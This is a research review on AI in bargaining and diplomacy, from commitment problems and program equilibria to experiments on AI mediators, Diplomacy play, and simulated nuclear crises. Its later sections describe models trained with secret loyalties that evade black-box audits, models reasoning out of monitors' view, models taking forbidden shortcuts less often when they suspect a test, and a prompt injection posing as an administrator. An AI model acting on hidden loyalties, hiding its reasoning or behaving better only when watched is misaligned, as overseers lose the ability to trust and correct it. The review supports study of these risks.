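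AI agents may be closer to the case in which hidden instructions bind nobody, because they need no commission and a client can rewrite their instructions in seconds. Showing the seller an agent's instructions proves little if the client could have given it others. A trait that the client can't remove would be more convincing. If a developer trained a model to honour every agreement it made, a client who used that model would be partly bound by the developer's choice, as long as the seller could check which model was running.

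Schelling also explains how such commitments can be undone. The person who took the buyer's bet earns nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer that person a small sum to cancel it. With an AI agent, the other side would approach the people who can change it, such as the client's engineers, the developer or the company that owns the computers. B's position is even worse, because its own government will be the party most eager to release it from its promise tomorrow.

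### When both sides commit first

If one side can win by committing first, the other side will want to commit sooner. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter in a culture where a signed offer is final. If their letters cross in the post, both may already have signed incompatible demands, and there is no sale. Someone who can't receive letters has an advantage, because the other side's letter can't deter them.

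In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) applies this to AIs that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such an AI gives in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse, so the first to commit can bully the others. Each therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand beyond Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other any demand beyond Kalai and Smorodinsky's. They adopted these standards before they met, and when they meet, they are locked into a war.

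One objection is that a very intelligent AI would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that it might, but that it gains an advantage in the race by committing before it becomes that intelligent. A second objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI may only need to alter its own code, and that people do carry out such threats where no law restrains them. He is not certain that the problem is big.

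Nobody seems to have a convincing solution to commitment races yet. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed one for artificial superintelligence, but within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author still thinks the method might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. A delay before commitments take effect might also help, because each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But both sides might then hold out until the last moment, hoping the other would withdraw.

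Commitment technology can therefore help or hurt bargaining. A device that let B promise A 0.35 tomorrow would also let B lock in an offer of 0.2, or let A lock in a demand for 0.5. Each side needs a commitment that depends on what the other commits to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* studies conditional commitments of this kind, and computer programs are a precise way to write them.

### Programs that read each other

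In a disarmament game, two states each choose to disarm or stay armed. If both disarm, each gets 2, and if both stay armed, each gets 1. If only one disarms, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, with staying armed as the betrayal.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both states submit this one:

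if the other program is identical to this one, disarm; otherwise, stay armed

The two programs match, so both states disarm and each gets 2. If one state submits a different program, the programs no longer match and the other state stays armed. The state that switched then gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. The states can therefore cooperate even if they play only once, without relying on reputation, future dealings or later punishment for cheating.

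Tennenholtz proves that programs like this can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to leave it as badly off as possible. Those outcomes include very lopsided deals as well as fair ones, so the states would still have to bargain over which program to submit. And if each submits a program that always stays armed, neither can gain by changing its own, so the bad outcome in which both stay armed also remains possible.

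The proof also depends on conditions that governments would find hard to meet. Both programs have to be written in an agreed language, both sides have to see the real programs, and neither side can be able to replace its program after reading the other's. Somebody also has to carry out the programs' choices. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to do this. Generals could therefore keep their missiles even if their side's program printed "disarm".

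Insisting on identical programs also makes cooperation easy to break. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would end cooperation, even though comments don't affect what a program does. Each program could instead run the other to see what it does, but if both simply do this, each waits for the other forever. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study versions of this approach in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Their advantage is that they treat two programs alike if they behave alike.

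*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its logic is sound, no opponent can exploit it. What two FairBots will do is less obvious, since each one's decision seems to depend on the other's.

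Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Suppose a formal system can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. That if-then claim follows from how the programs work, so the theorem guarantees a proof that both cooperate. Given enough computing power, each program finds that proof and cooperates. This works even if different people wrote the two programs in different languages.

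FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could exploit that program by defecting. A second program, PrudentBot, does exploit it, because PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot would therefore defect against a state that disarmed unconditionally.

Nobody can yet write such proofs about a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers rather than on readable rules. But a model could write a short program and let the program act. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether models can understand programs like these in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. They took 239 programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, removed comments and informative strategy names, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always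 cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers also scrambled all the remaining names in the code.

Newer models would probably do better. But these programs were not written to fool a reader, as a rival's might be, and being wrong about one program in eight is far too often for an arms treaty. In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Some copies were told to deceive when it helped them. Feints came mainly from these copies, which did not do much better than their opponents. After each set of ten rounds, though, every agent could rewrite its program in response to the other's. That is reasonable in a game, but B must be unable to do it after A has given up its chance to fight.

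### How models behave when promises bind

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting models to cooperate. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, played four games in which each player gains by not cooperating. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

When nothing bound them to cooperate, the newer models nearly always defected, so greater capability did not solve the problem. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games and lost points as a result.

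The researchers then changed the rules. In some games, the models could sign contracts requiring payments for particular actions. In the disarmament game, for example, each state could agree that if it stayed armed, it would pay the other state 2. Staying armed while the other disarmed would then bring 1 instead of 3, and disarming would be better whatever the other did. In other games, players could hand their decision to a shared agent that followed a published plan, such as "disarm for both if both sign up, but stay armed for anyone who signs up alone". Tewolde and colleagues call this agent a mediator, but unlike an ordinary mediator, it acts for the parties.

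The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column is from a simulation in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others.

| Arrangement | Share of the gain | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their own and their past partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| New partners, with their own records | 32% | not measured |
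| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Shared agent | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts and shared agents worked best, and they worked better under competitive pressure. This is encouraging for ordinary commerce, where courts can enforce contracts. But the researchers' software made every payment and carried out every plan, so the experiment shows only that models can make good use of enforcement that already exists.

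Repeated play works without an enforcer because each side can punish the other later. It is of little help to A, which will soon be too weak to punish B.

### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Law-Following AI 3* observes that a state acts only through its agents. A rival will hesitate to sign a deal if it doubts that those agents will carry it out. If AIs come to do much of a government's work, the credibility of its promises could depend partly on how those AIs respond to orders.

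*Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that obey their government except when an order would breach a particular treaty. If a treaty entitled state A to a share of something state B controlled, B's logistics, intelligence and weapons would run on agents that refused to help withhold that share. Each state would keep its own agents, so neither would have to submit to a shared AI system.

One agreement that the article presents as a goal raises a problem much like A and B's. A country that leads in AI might promise to share the future benefits with its rivals so that they don't attack or race to catch up. But once it is far ahead, it will have little reason to keep that promise. The article lists this among the main obstacles to AI treaties, along with intrusive inspections and the danger that clever agents will find loopholes.

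An AI agent's refusal to break a treaty is a limited safeguard, because B can give the job to people or to agents without the restriction. The treaty binds B only to the extent that B depends on the restricted agents and can't replace them quickly. The guarantee is fairly good if B would need five years to rebuild its army, but there is almost no guarantee if B could retrain the software over a weekend.

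### An enforcer with power of its own

An AI enforcer might not have to be very powerful. In the first example, B gains 0.15 tomorrow by giving A 0.2 instead of 0.35. If B had already deposited something worth more than 0.15 with the enforcer, and was certain to lose it by cheating, B would do better to keep its promise. If the enforcer caught only half of all cheating, the deposit would have to be worth more than 0.30.

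The deposit has to be out of B's reach, which is difficult when B is about to become the stronger state. Money in a bank that B's army could occupy would guarantee little. If A held the deposit instead, A could keep it whatever B did.

The enforcer could instead slow the shift in power by controlling some of B's new weapons or computing capacity. A has no reason to attack today if it will have at least a 40 percent chance of winning tomorrow, even if B dictates the terms then. The enforcer would only have to keep the balance of power from moving too far in one step, without completely disarming anyone.

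The most ambitious version is an enforcer that could defeat either state. The two sides would have to hand over their weapons in small, matched steps, because a large step could give one side a reason to attack. *AI 2027* describes a similar process, the gradual replacement of chips.

How well an AI enforcer can make promises binding depends on who can switch it off. If B can do so alone, B will eventually do it, and A will expect this when they make the agreement. If both must agree, neither can escape alone, but the side that benefits from a mistake can block its correction. The parties could give the switch to a third country, but B could bribe or threaten that country, as the seller in Schelling's example could buy off the holder of the bet. An expiry date would let the parties renegotiate, but if power had shifted by then, the original problem would return.

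Even without a legal right to switch the enforcer off, a side could stop it by disrupting the electricity, chips or communications it needs, all of which must be located in somebody's territory. If destroying it in a surprise attack would give one side a large advantage, the enforcer would create the kind of first-strike danger that Powell describes.

Mistakes are more dangerous when nobody can overrule them. If an enforcer had a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a state had cheated, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 years would be about 39 percent. Taking a deposit by mistake would be unfair but survivable, unlike launching missiles by mistake. Milder penalties make errors less harmful but also deter less, so an enforcer that can't detect cheating reliably has to accept either weak deterrence or the risk of doing grave harm by mistake.

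An enforcer that never made a mistake could still enforce bad terms forever, including terms that benefited only the leaders who signed them. Even well-meant terms can be badly suited to weapons, industries or countries that nobody foresaw. *Treaty-Following AI* considers having agents interpret treaties under the ordinary rules of international law, or under special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes. A tribunal seems much safer if it can correct the enforcer. But A would then have to trust the tribunal, and the stronger B became, the harder it might be for the judges to rule against B.

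An enforcer between states also might not satisfy their leaders. Powell describes a government that could gain from a war that would leave its country worse off, because victory would help it stay in power at home. To get such leaders to sign, the treaty might have to protect their position, and the enforcer would then be keeping a regime in power as well as preventing war.

### Faster change, and more to lose

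Rapid progress in AI could make all of this harder. If A's chance of winning fell from 70 percent today to 50 percent tomorrow, B would have to offer A at least 0.4 tomorrow to avoid a war then, and A could get 1.4 from peace today. If it fell to 30 percent instead, A would attack. A technology that packs ten years of ordinary growth into one could lead states to war over rivalries they have managed peacefully.

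Higher stakes also give everyone more reason to settle, which is the usual reply and the one *Freeing Thucydides* makes, but in the example that isn't always enough to prevent war. If AI weapons raised the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.3 for each side, war today would be worth only 1.1 to A. But A's threat to fight tomorrow would also be weaker, so B could offer A nothing. Peace would then be worth only 1 to A, and A would still attack. When B dictates terms, A prefers peace only if war costs each side more than 0.4.

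The reply works much better if A keeps some bargaining power. If the two sides would split tomorrow's savings from peace evenly, A would get 0.3 tomorrow and 1.3 in total. At a war cost of 0.1, A expects exactly the same total from fighting, so any increase in the cost makes peace better for A. Whether higher stakes prevent this war therefore depends on whether the weaker side can expect decent treatment later, which B cannot promise without help.

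Powell shows that a state in an arms race may choose war over paying for deterrence indefinitely. If AI makes deterrence much more expensive, an enforceable treaty would save more money, but war would also become more attractive if no one can enforce a treaty.

Timing may therefore matter as much as technology. B has to bind itself while A is still strong enough to choose whether to attack. In the follow-up to *AI 2027*, making enough chips for the enforcer takes nearly a year. If A's advantage will last only six months, the enforcer that is supposed to hold B to its promise won't be ready when A has to decide.

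## How AI has performed in disputes, diplomacy and simulated crises

Governments close to war usually have a long history of grievances, which tests of price haggling leave out. Researchers have added some of that by using AI in angry disputes, a board game full of betrayal, and simulated nuclear crises. These tests are closer to bargaining between enemies, but nearly everyone in them was playing a role, and most of the models now have stronger successors.

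### Anger in disputes

For *KODIS*, Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries to role-play a dispute over a basketball jersey. The team includes Jonathan Gratch, a computer scientist who studies emotion in negotiation. One person plays a buyer who ordered the jersey for a sick nephew and thinks the seller sent the wrong one. The other plays the seller, who thinks the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can negotiate the refund, the reviews and any apologies, or walk away.

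Hale and colleagues distinguish disputes like this from ordinary deals. A shopper who dislikes one car dealer can go to another, but the buyer of the jersey is stuck with this seller. Earlier experiments found that anger often wins concessions in deal-making. In a dispute, it tends to provoke more anger and make both sides less willing to compromise. In one KODIS conversation, the seller offered to delete both reviews, which would have given the buyer what they had first asked for, but the two were already trading insults and the talks collapsed.

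An AI that has learned to win price negotiations through pressure might therefore do badly in a dispute. In the haggling tests, the models that opened with extreme demands faced counterparts who had no grievance against them.

### AI as a mediator

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published one of the best-known experiments in AI mediation in the journal *Science*. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their views on divisive political questions. A system called the Habermas Machine drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. But they were discussing opinions rather than bargaining, so unlike parties to a dispute, they did not have to give anything up.

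*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediators in the jersey dispute. In each of 164 disputes, a person played the seller and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a human mediator hired online, and some had no mediator. With the AI mediator, a small model rated the need for help after every message, and GPT-5 wrote to both sides when the rating was high enough.

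| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Mediator's chances to speak that it used to suggest a trade | 38% | 7% | – |

The AI's lower failure rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The AI had a clearer effect on mood. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 before the AI spoke to 0.18 afterwards, while human mediators made no significant difference. But another AI model scored the emotions, and although its anger scores agreed moderately well with human raters' scores, its fear and sadness scores hardly agreed at all. For anger alone, the differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance.

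The AI was also much more specific. In one dispute, it suggested that the buyer apologise briefly and that the seller remove a review and give 20 percent store credit. A human mediator told another pair that both would have to make some compromises. When the two sides' priorities differed most, so that there was more to gain from trades, pairs with the AI mediator seemed to find better deals than pairs with a human one, though this result also narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

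Both kinds of mediator had a large advantage over real ones because they could see how much each issue mattered to each side. Before the dispute, each seller had divided 100 points among the issues to show their importance, and the researchers had done the same for the buyer. A real mediator has to ask the parties for this information, and they may exaggerate. The human mediators were also novices, and Hale and Gratch say that high-stakes professional use would require a comparison with trained mediators. Since either side could walk away, some of the failures may reflect how GPT-4o behaves rather than how people do.

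Earlier work by the same group suggests that language models could also advise human mediators. Mediators whose behaviour happened to match what a model would have advised got better results. This doesn't prove that the advice would have helped the others, since good mediators might already be more likely to act as the model would advise. But it fits the view of Hale, one of the researchers, who argues in *Are AI Negotiators Effective?* (2025) that AI should support human negotiators rather than act as an arbiter.

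*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents play both the disputants and the mediator. This makes it easy to compare styles of mediation, but it can't show whether a real, furious person would calm down.

### Cicero's victories at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They make alliances in private conversations but don't have to keep their promises. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI player that combined a language model with a separate planning program. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of those who played more than one game.

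Press reports described Cicero as skilled at negotiation and trickery. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested this in 24 games between Cicero and people who knew that some of their opponents were machines. Copies of Cicero won 20 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero was the stronger player even after accounting for its larger share of seats.

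To measure persuasion, the researchers had people enter their intended moves before each round of talks. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient made the suggested move instead of the one they had planned. People succeeded in 21 percent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in only 11 percent. The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, varying the kinds of messages some copies could send. The most useful kind was worth about 0.2 extra supply centres, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France rather than Russia was worth 2.8 extra centres. Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing better moves.

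The games also show how hard it can be for an AI diplomat to earn trust. Even if it keeps its word, it might face more suspicion than a human who doesn't. Cicero broke its commitments in about 0.8 percent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 percent of their messages to each other. This difference is uncertain because the program that detected broken commitments made many mistakes. But people suspected 14 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7 percent of those from other people. They also lied in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2 percent of their messages to each other.

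An AI negotiator's actions might also send the wrong message. Meta built Diplodocus for a version of Diplomacy without conversation, in which players signal their intentions through their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), expert players recall that it once moved into an Austrian home centre early in a game, which people would often see as an act of war, and that it abandoned areas people would consider vital to defend. One expert thought players could improve their average results by copying it. In a real crisis, though, a move that makes good military sense could start a war if the other side misread it.

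### Newer models at the same game

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) showed that ordinary language models can play full games of Diplomacy without the special training Cicero needed. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best. The models still made basic errors, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 percent of their orders.

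o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held it back, because it was reluctant to take land from allies. They reran the games without conversation, and o3 then beat Kimi K2 by a clear margin, whereas with conversation the two had scored about the same. If this explanation is right, o3's diplomacy bound o3 as well as its neighbours. That could be reassuring in a treaty partner, although a client who wanted to win might disagree.

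In another test, a model playing Turkey had one round of talks to win over six powers that all considered it an enemy. Lies and sincere apologies worked far more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message posing as an administrator's command, a form of prompt injection, succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and improved relations by more than twice as much. The targets were all copies of Mistral-Small, a small model that had not been warned about such tricks, so a government's AI should be harder to fool.

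No people played in these games, so they don't show whether newer models persuade people better than Cicero did. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, studied games between people and found that players who discussed specific moves and built rapport tended to gain more territory. Language models used a different mix of tactics, though training on human games brought them closer to the human mix. But players in strong positions may have more to talk about, so copying how successful players talk wouldn't necessarily produce their results.

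### Tools for peace negotiators

Strategic Headwinds, a project of the Futures Lab at the think tank CSIS, aims to support Western diplomats in talks over Ukraine. IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a summary of an article in The Economist, says the system draws on 374 past peace agreements, records of experts playing through the negotiations, and specialists' views on possible trade-offs. The system includes a simulator that assesses possible deals on territory, security, justice and economics, and AI "advisers" modelled on historical leaders.

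A tool like this might remind negotiators of a clause that worked elsewhere, or show how a concession on security could be traded for one on territory. But past agreements are a biased sample, because talks that failed left no treaty to study. Models can also rely too heavily on history. League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, report in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that in their AI-played games of the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. An AI adviser with the same tendency might recommend a settlement that suited Bosnia in 1995 to a country with quite different problems.

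Diplomats can also use AI to practise. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a five-turn exercise in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from NATO countries faced a Russian government simulated by ChatGPT. In the scenario, Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort, and NATO has to decide how to respond. The exercise put participants under pressure from an opponent that reacted to them. How well it prepared them depends on how closely ChatGPT's behaviour resembles the Kremlin's, which is very hard to check from outside.

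Building a simulator for diplomats is much easier than showing that it improved a treaty. IADS describes what Strategic Headwinds is meant to do but doesn't identify any offer or concession that came from the system in real talks.

### Nuclear crises between models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in simulated disputes over territory, resources, alliances and survival. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. Every turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose what they would actually do. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

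In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning a nuclear attack on the enemy's homeland. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme action, and a rule for simulating accidents escalated it to all-out war.

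Eight of the options open to the models were concessions of some kind, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other reduced its level of violence only 25 percent of the time. A human negotiator might have concluded from this that threats were a bad way to get concessions, but the models kept making them.

Overall, the models did what they had announced about 70 percent of the time. Claude did so 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but in the middle range of escalation, where the fighting turned nuclear, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents could see this record and still failed to adjust. A government that tested a rival's AI on minor trade disputes might similarly misjudge how it would act in a crisis.

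GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost all four of its games against other models when it had no deadline, but it won six of eight when it had one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose a broad nuclear attack, while Gemini was expecting a conventional one. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may have contributed to the change. Still, negotiators often work against a deadline, and a test without one could make a model look much safer than it is.

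### Why the results depend on the game

Payne's results made alarming headlines, and wargaming specialists objected to some of the conclusions people drew. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also find the models' aggression unsurprising. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data.

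This is a good reason not to use such games to predict what a president would do. It is a weaker objection when the question is how an AI negotiator would behave, because then the models are the right thing to study. However, their behaviour depends heavily on the details of the game.

League and Dawson simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers without setting any goals, and the AI players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson suspect that the goals set in a game matter more than the models' dispositions, but they say they ran each version too few times to settle the matter. Their players could also write their own moves, while Payne's chose from a list. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which may have made a concession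 look like a step towards defeat. If League and Dawson are right, the danger may come largely from the instructions an AI is given, and an AI told to win a border dispute should behave differently from one told to seek a settlement both sides can accept.

The accident rule is another problem because it could make a chosen action more violent but never less, and accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises how Payne designed and interpreted this rule. Accidents can't explain why the models refused to make concessions, but they may have made some games escalate faster.

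The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against a rival that couldn't retaliate. In a version where the nuclear power was certain to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with an English prompt, it recommended a launch 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Its Japanese reasoning often mentioned the human toll, which the prompt had left out. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs, whatever the language. The prompt told the models that their leaders expected to win and presented the scenario as a game, so these rates are weak evidence of what the models would recommend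 in a real war.

A much larger test found lower rates of nuclear threats and strikes. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 responses. When asked how far to escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or strike between 8 and 23 percent of the time, and most of these choices were threats. These rates are shares of single answers, whereas Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games. One of Payne's games involved about 32 decisions. If each independently had a 10 percent chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, 97 percent of games would contain at least one. For strikes alone, the highest rate of any model was 1.9 percent, which by the same calculation would put a strike in about 46 percent of games. The length of Payne's games could therefore explain part of the difference,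 but probably not all of it.

Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. They asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43 percent of the questions about escalation. A minister who asked about the same crisis twice could therefore get different recommendations. Before relying on an AI in such talks, a government would need to test it many times with the instructions, deadlines and languages it would use in them.

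### A real dispute between two AIs

None of these studies had both sides of a real dispute let AIs settle it. The employees in Project Deal had real belongings at stake but weren't in a dispute. The dispute in Hale and Gratch's study was over an imaginary jersey, and one of the parties was a machine.

AI may enter high-stakes bargaining first through ordinary legal disputes. The Program on Negotiation (2025), based at Harvard, describes JusticeTech, an Ohio State University project that is developing AI tools for people without a lawyer in eviction and truancy cases. An eviction case can determine whether someone keeps their home. The tools are meant to help people negotiate, but the people still decide what to accept.

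A first trial could use disputes over rental deposits. Researchers would randomly assign each pair of volunteers, a landlord and a tenant, to AI agents or an experienced human mediator. In the AI group, each side would brief its own agent, and the agents would have a day to agree on a sum. The researchers would compare how many cases settled, what each side received and whether the landlord had paid three months later. At first, either side could reject the agents' terms. In a later round, the terms would be binding, and the researchers could see how many people still volunteered.

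A tenant who told their agent the truth would risk only a few hundred dollars, but a government that told its AI how much territory it was secretly willing to give up would risk far more, especially if the other side had helped build the AI.

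## Whether rivals could trust each other's AI, or a shared one

Suppose two rival states, A and B, ask an AI to propose a border. This requires little trust, because each state can check the map with its own generals and reject the proposal. But A has to trust the AI when it reports something only B knows, such as that B would go to war over a certain port. Both states have to trust it if they give it their secrets or let it control weapons after the deal.

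Before relying on the AI in these ways, A has to believe that nobody trained or instructed it to favour B, that the AI in the talks is the one A examined, and that it will behave as it did during the examination. B needs the same assurances, except that its concern is favouritism towards A. Governments have similar worries about human envoys, but an AI can be retrained much faster than a person.

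### Who built the model

One side may have built the AI, or be on good terms with the company that did. INSEAD Knowledge warns that in business, powerful companies could impose their choice of negotiating agent on smaller ones. A small supplier might put up with that, but a nuclear power is unlikely to accept its enemy's AI without some way to rule out tampering.

*AI Integrity* (2026) describes three ways to subvert a model. One is to give it a general political bias, which existing tests can detect reliably. Another is to add a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. For example, a drone could work normally but refuse to fire when it detected a certain marking. The third is to give the model a secret loyalty, which makes it covertly serve a particular person or organisation. A negotiator with a backdoor might reveal A's limit when B's envoy used a certain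 phrase. One that was secretly loyal to B might only give A slightly bad advice whenever a decision was close.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a simple loyalty of this kind to see whether auditors could find it. They trained three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 1 percent of similar conversations about other politicians.

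The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. They asked about hidden loyalties directly and tried tricks such as writing the start of a confession for the model to complete. These methods never exposed the loyalty unless the auditors knew which politician it favoured, in which case direct questions exposed it in 10 to 17 percent of answers. Knowing only which circumstances activated the loyalty was not enough.

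Rival states have an advantage here, because each knows whom to suspect. A would ask the model about loyalty to B, and if it asked often enough, it might get a revealing answer. But the model could instead be loyal to its developer, a third country or one faction in B's government. An intelligence service would also have far more time and money than two researchers to hide what it had done.

### The model at the table

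When A inspects B's model, A learns only about the version it inspected. B could retrain the model slightly the next day, or leave it unchanged and add a line to its instructions. A signed mandate would show what the agent may agree to, but not what else its client has told it.

A probably wouldn't notice the change by talking to the model. On ordinary requests, Lamerton and Roger's altered models gave almost the same probabilities to each next word as the originals did. Comparing the files would work better. A short digital fingerprint computed from all the model's weights changes if anyone alters even one of them. If the fingerprints match, A knows it has the same model but still doesn't know what the model will do.

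Nobody can read a model's weights the way a lawyer reads a contract. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which investigators recovered some hidden objectives from models' inner workings under controlled conditions, but this falls far short of certifying that a model has no hidden objectives.

A could also read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, but this check is getting weaker. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are fading, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, says that without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier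 models could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes. A model with this ability might also work out how to favour B without showing it in its written reasoning.

### Two copies of one model

If neither side will accept the other's AI, both might use the same commercial model. Neither would then have a more skilled negotiator than the other, and both could examine the same system. But a hidden flaw would affect both sides, and the company that built the model would have influence over both.

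Each side could also practise against its own copy of the AI. Suppose the seller of the used machine has its copy play the buyer a thousand times, and finds that it usually opens at 70 when its limit is 100 and at 60 when its limit is 85. If the real buyer's agent opens at 70, the seller can guess that the buyer's limit is close to 100. The buyer could make its offers less predictable, but it would have to know that the seller might be able to predict them.

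Two copies of a language model with different secret instructions may act very differently, so using the same model doesn't give the two sides the assurance that identical programs would.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

A could put the AI through hundreds of practice negotiations and see whether it ever betrayed its client. That would be good evidence if the AI couldn't tell practice from the real thing. But 凤凰网 reports that in one of AISI's tests before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it was being evaluated. Watching the model behave well therefore can't rule out that it did so because it suspected a test, though the finding doesn't show that this happened.

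peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the effect directly. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one task. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference, with 57 percent before and 53 percent after. This was a couple of days' work and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is what one would expect if newer models adjust to being watched.

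Developers have published little about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic's tools linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to something it chose to do in 43 percent of audit transcripts. The company barely estimated how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

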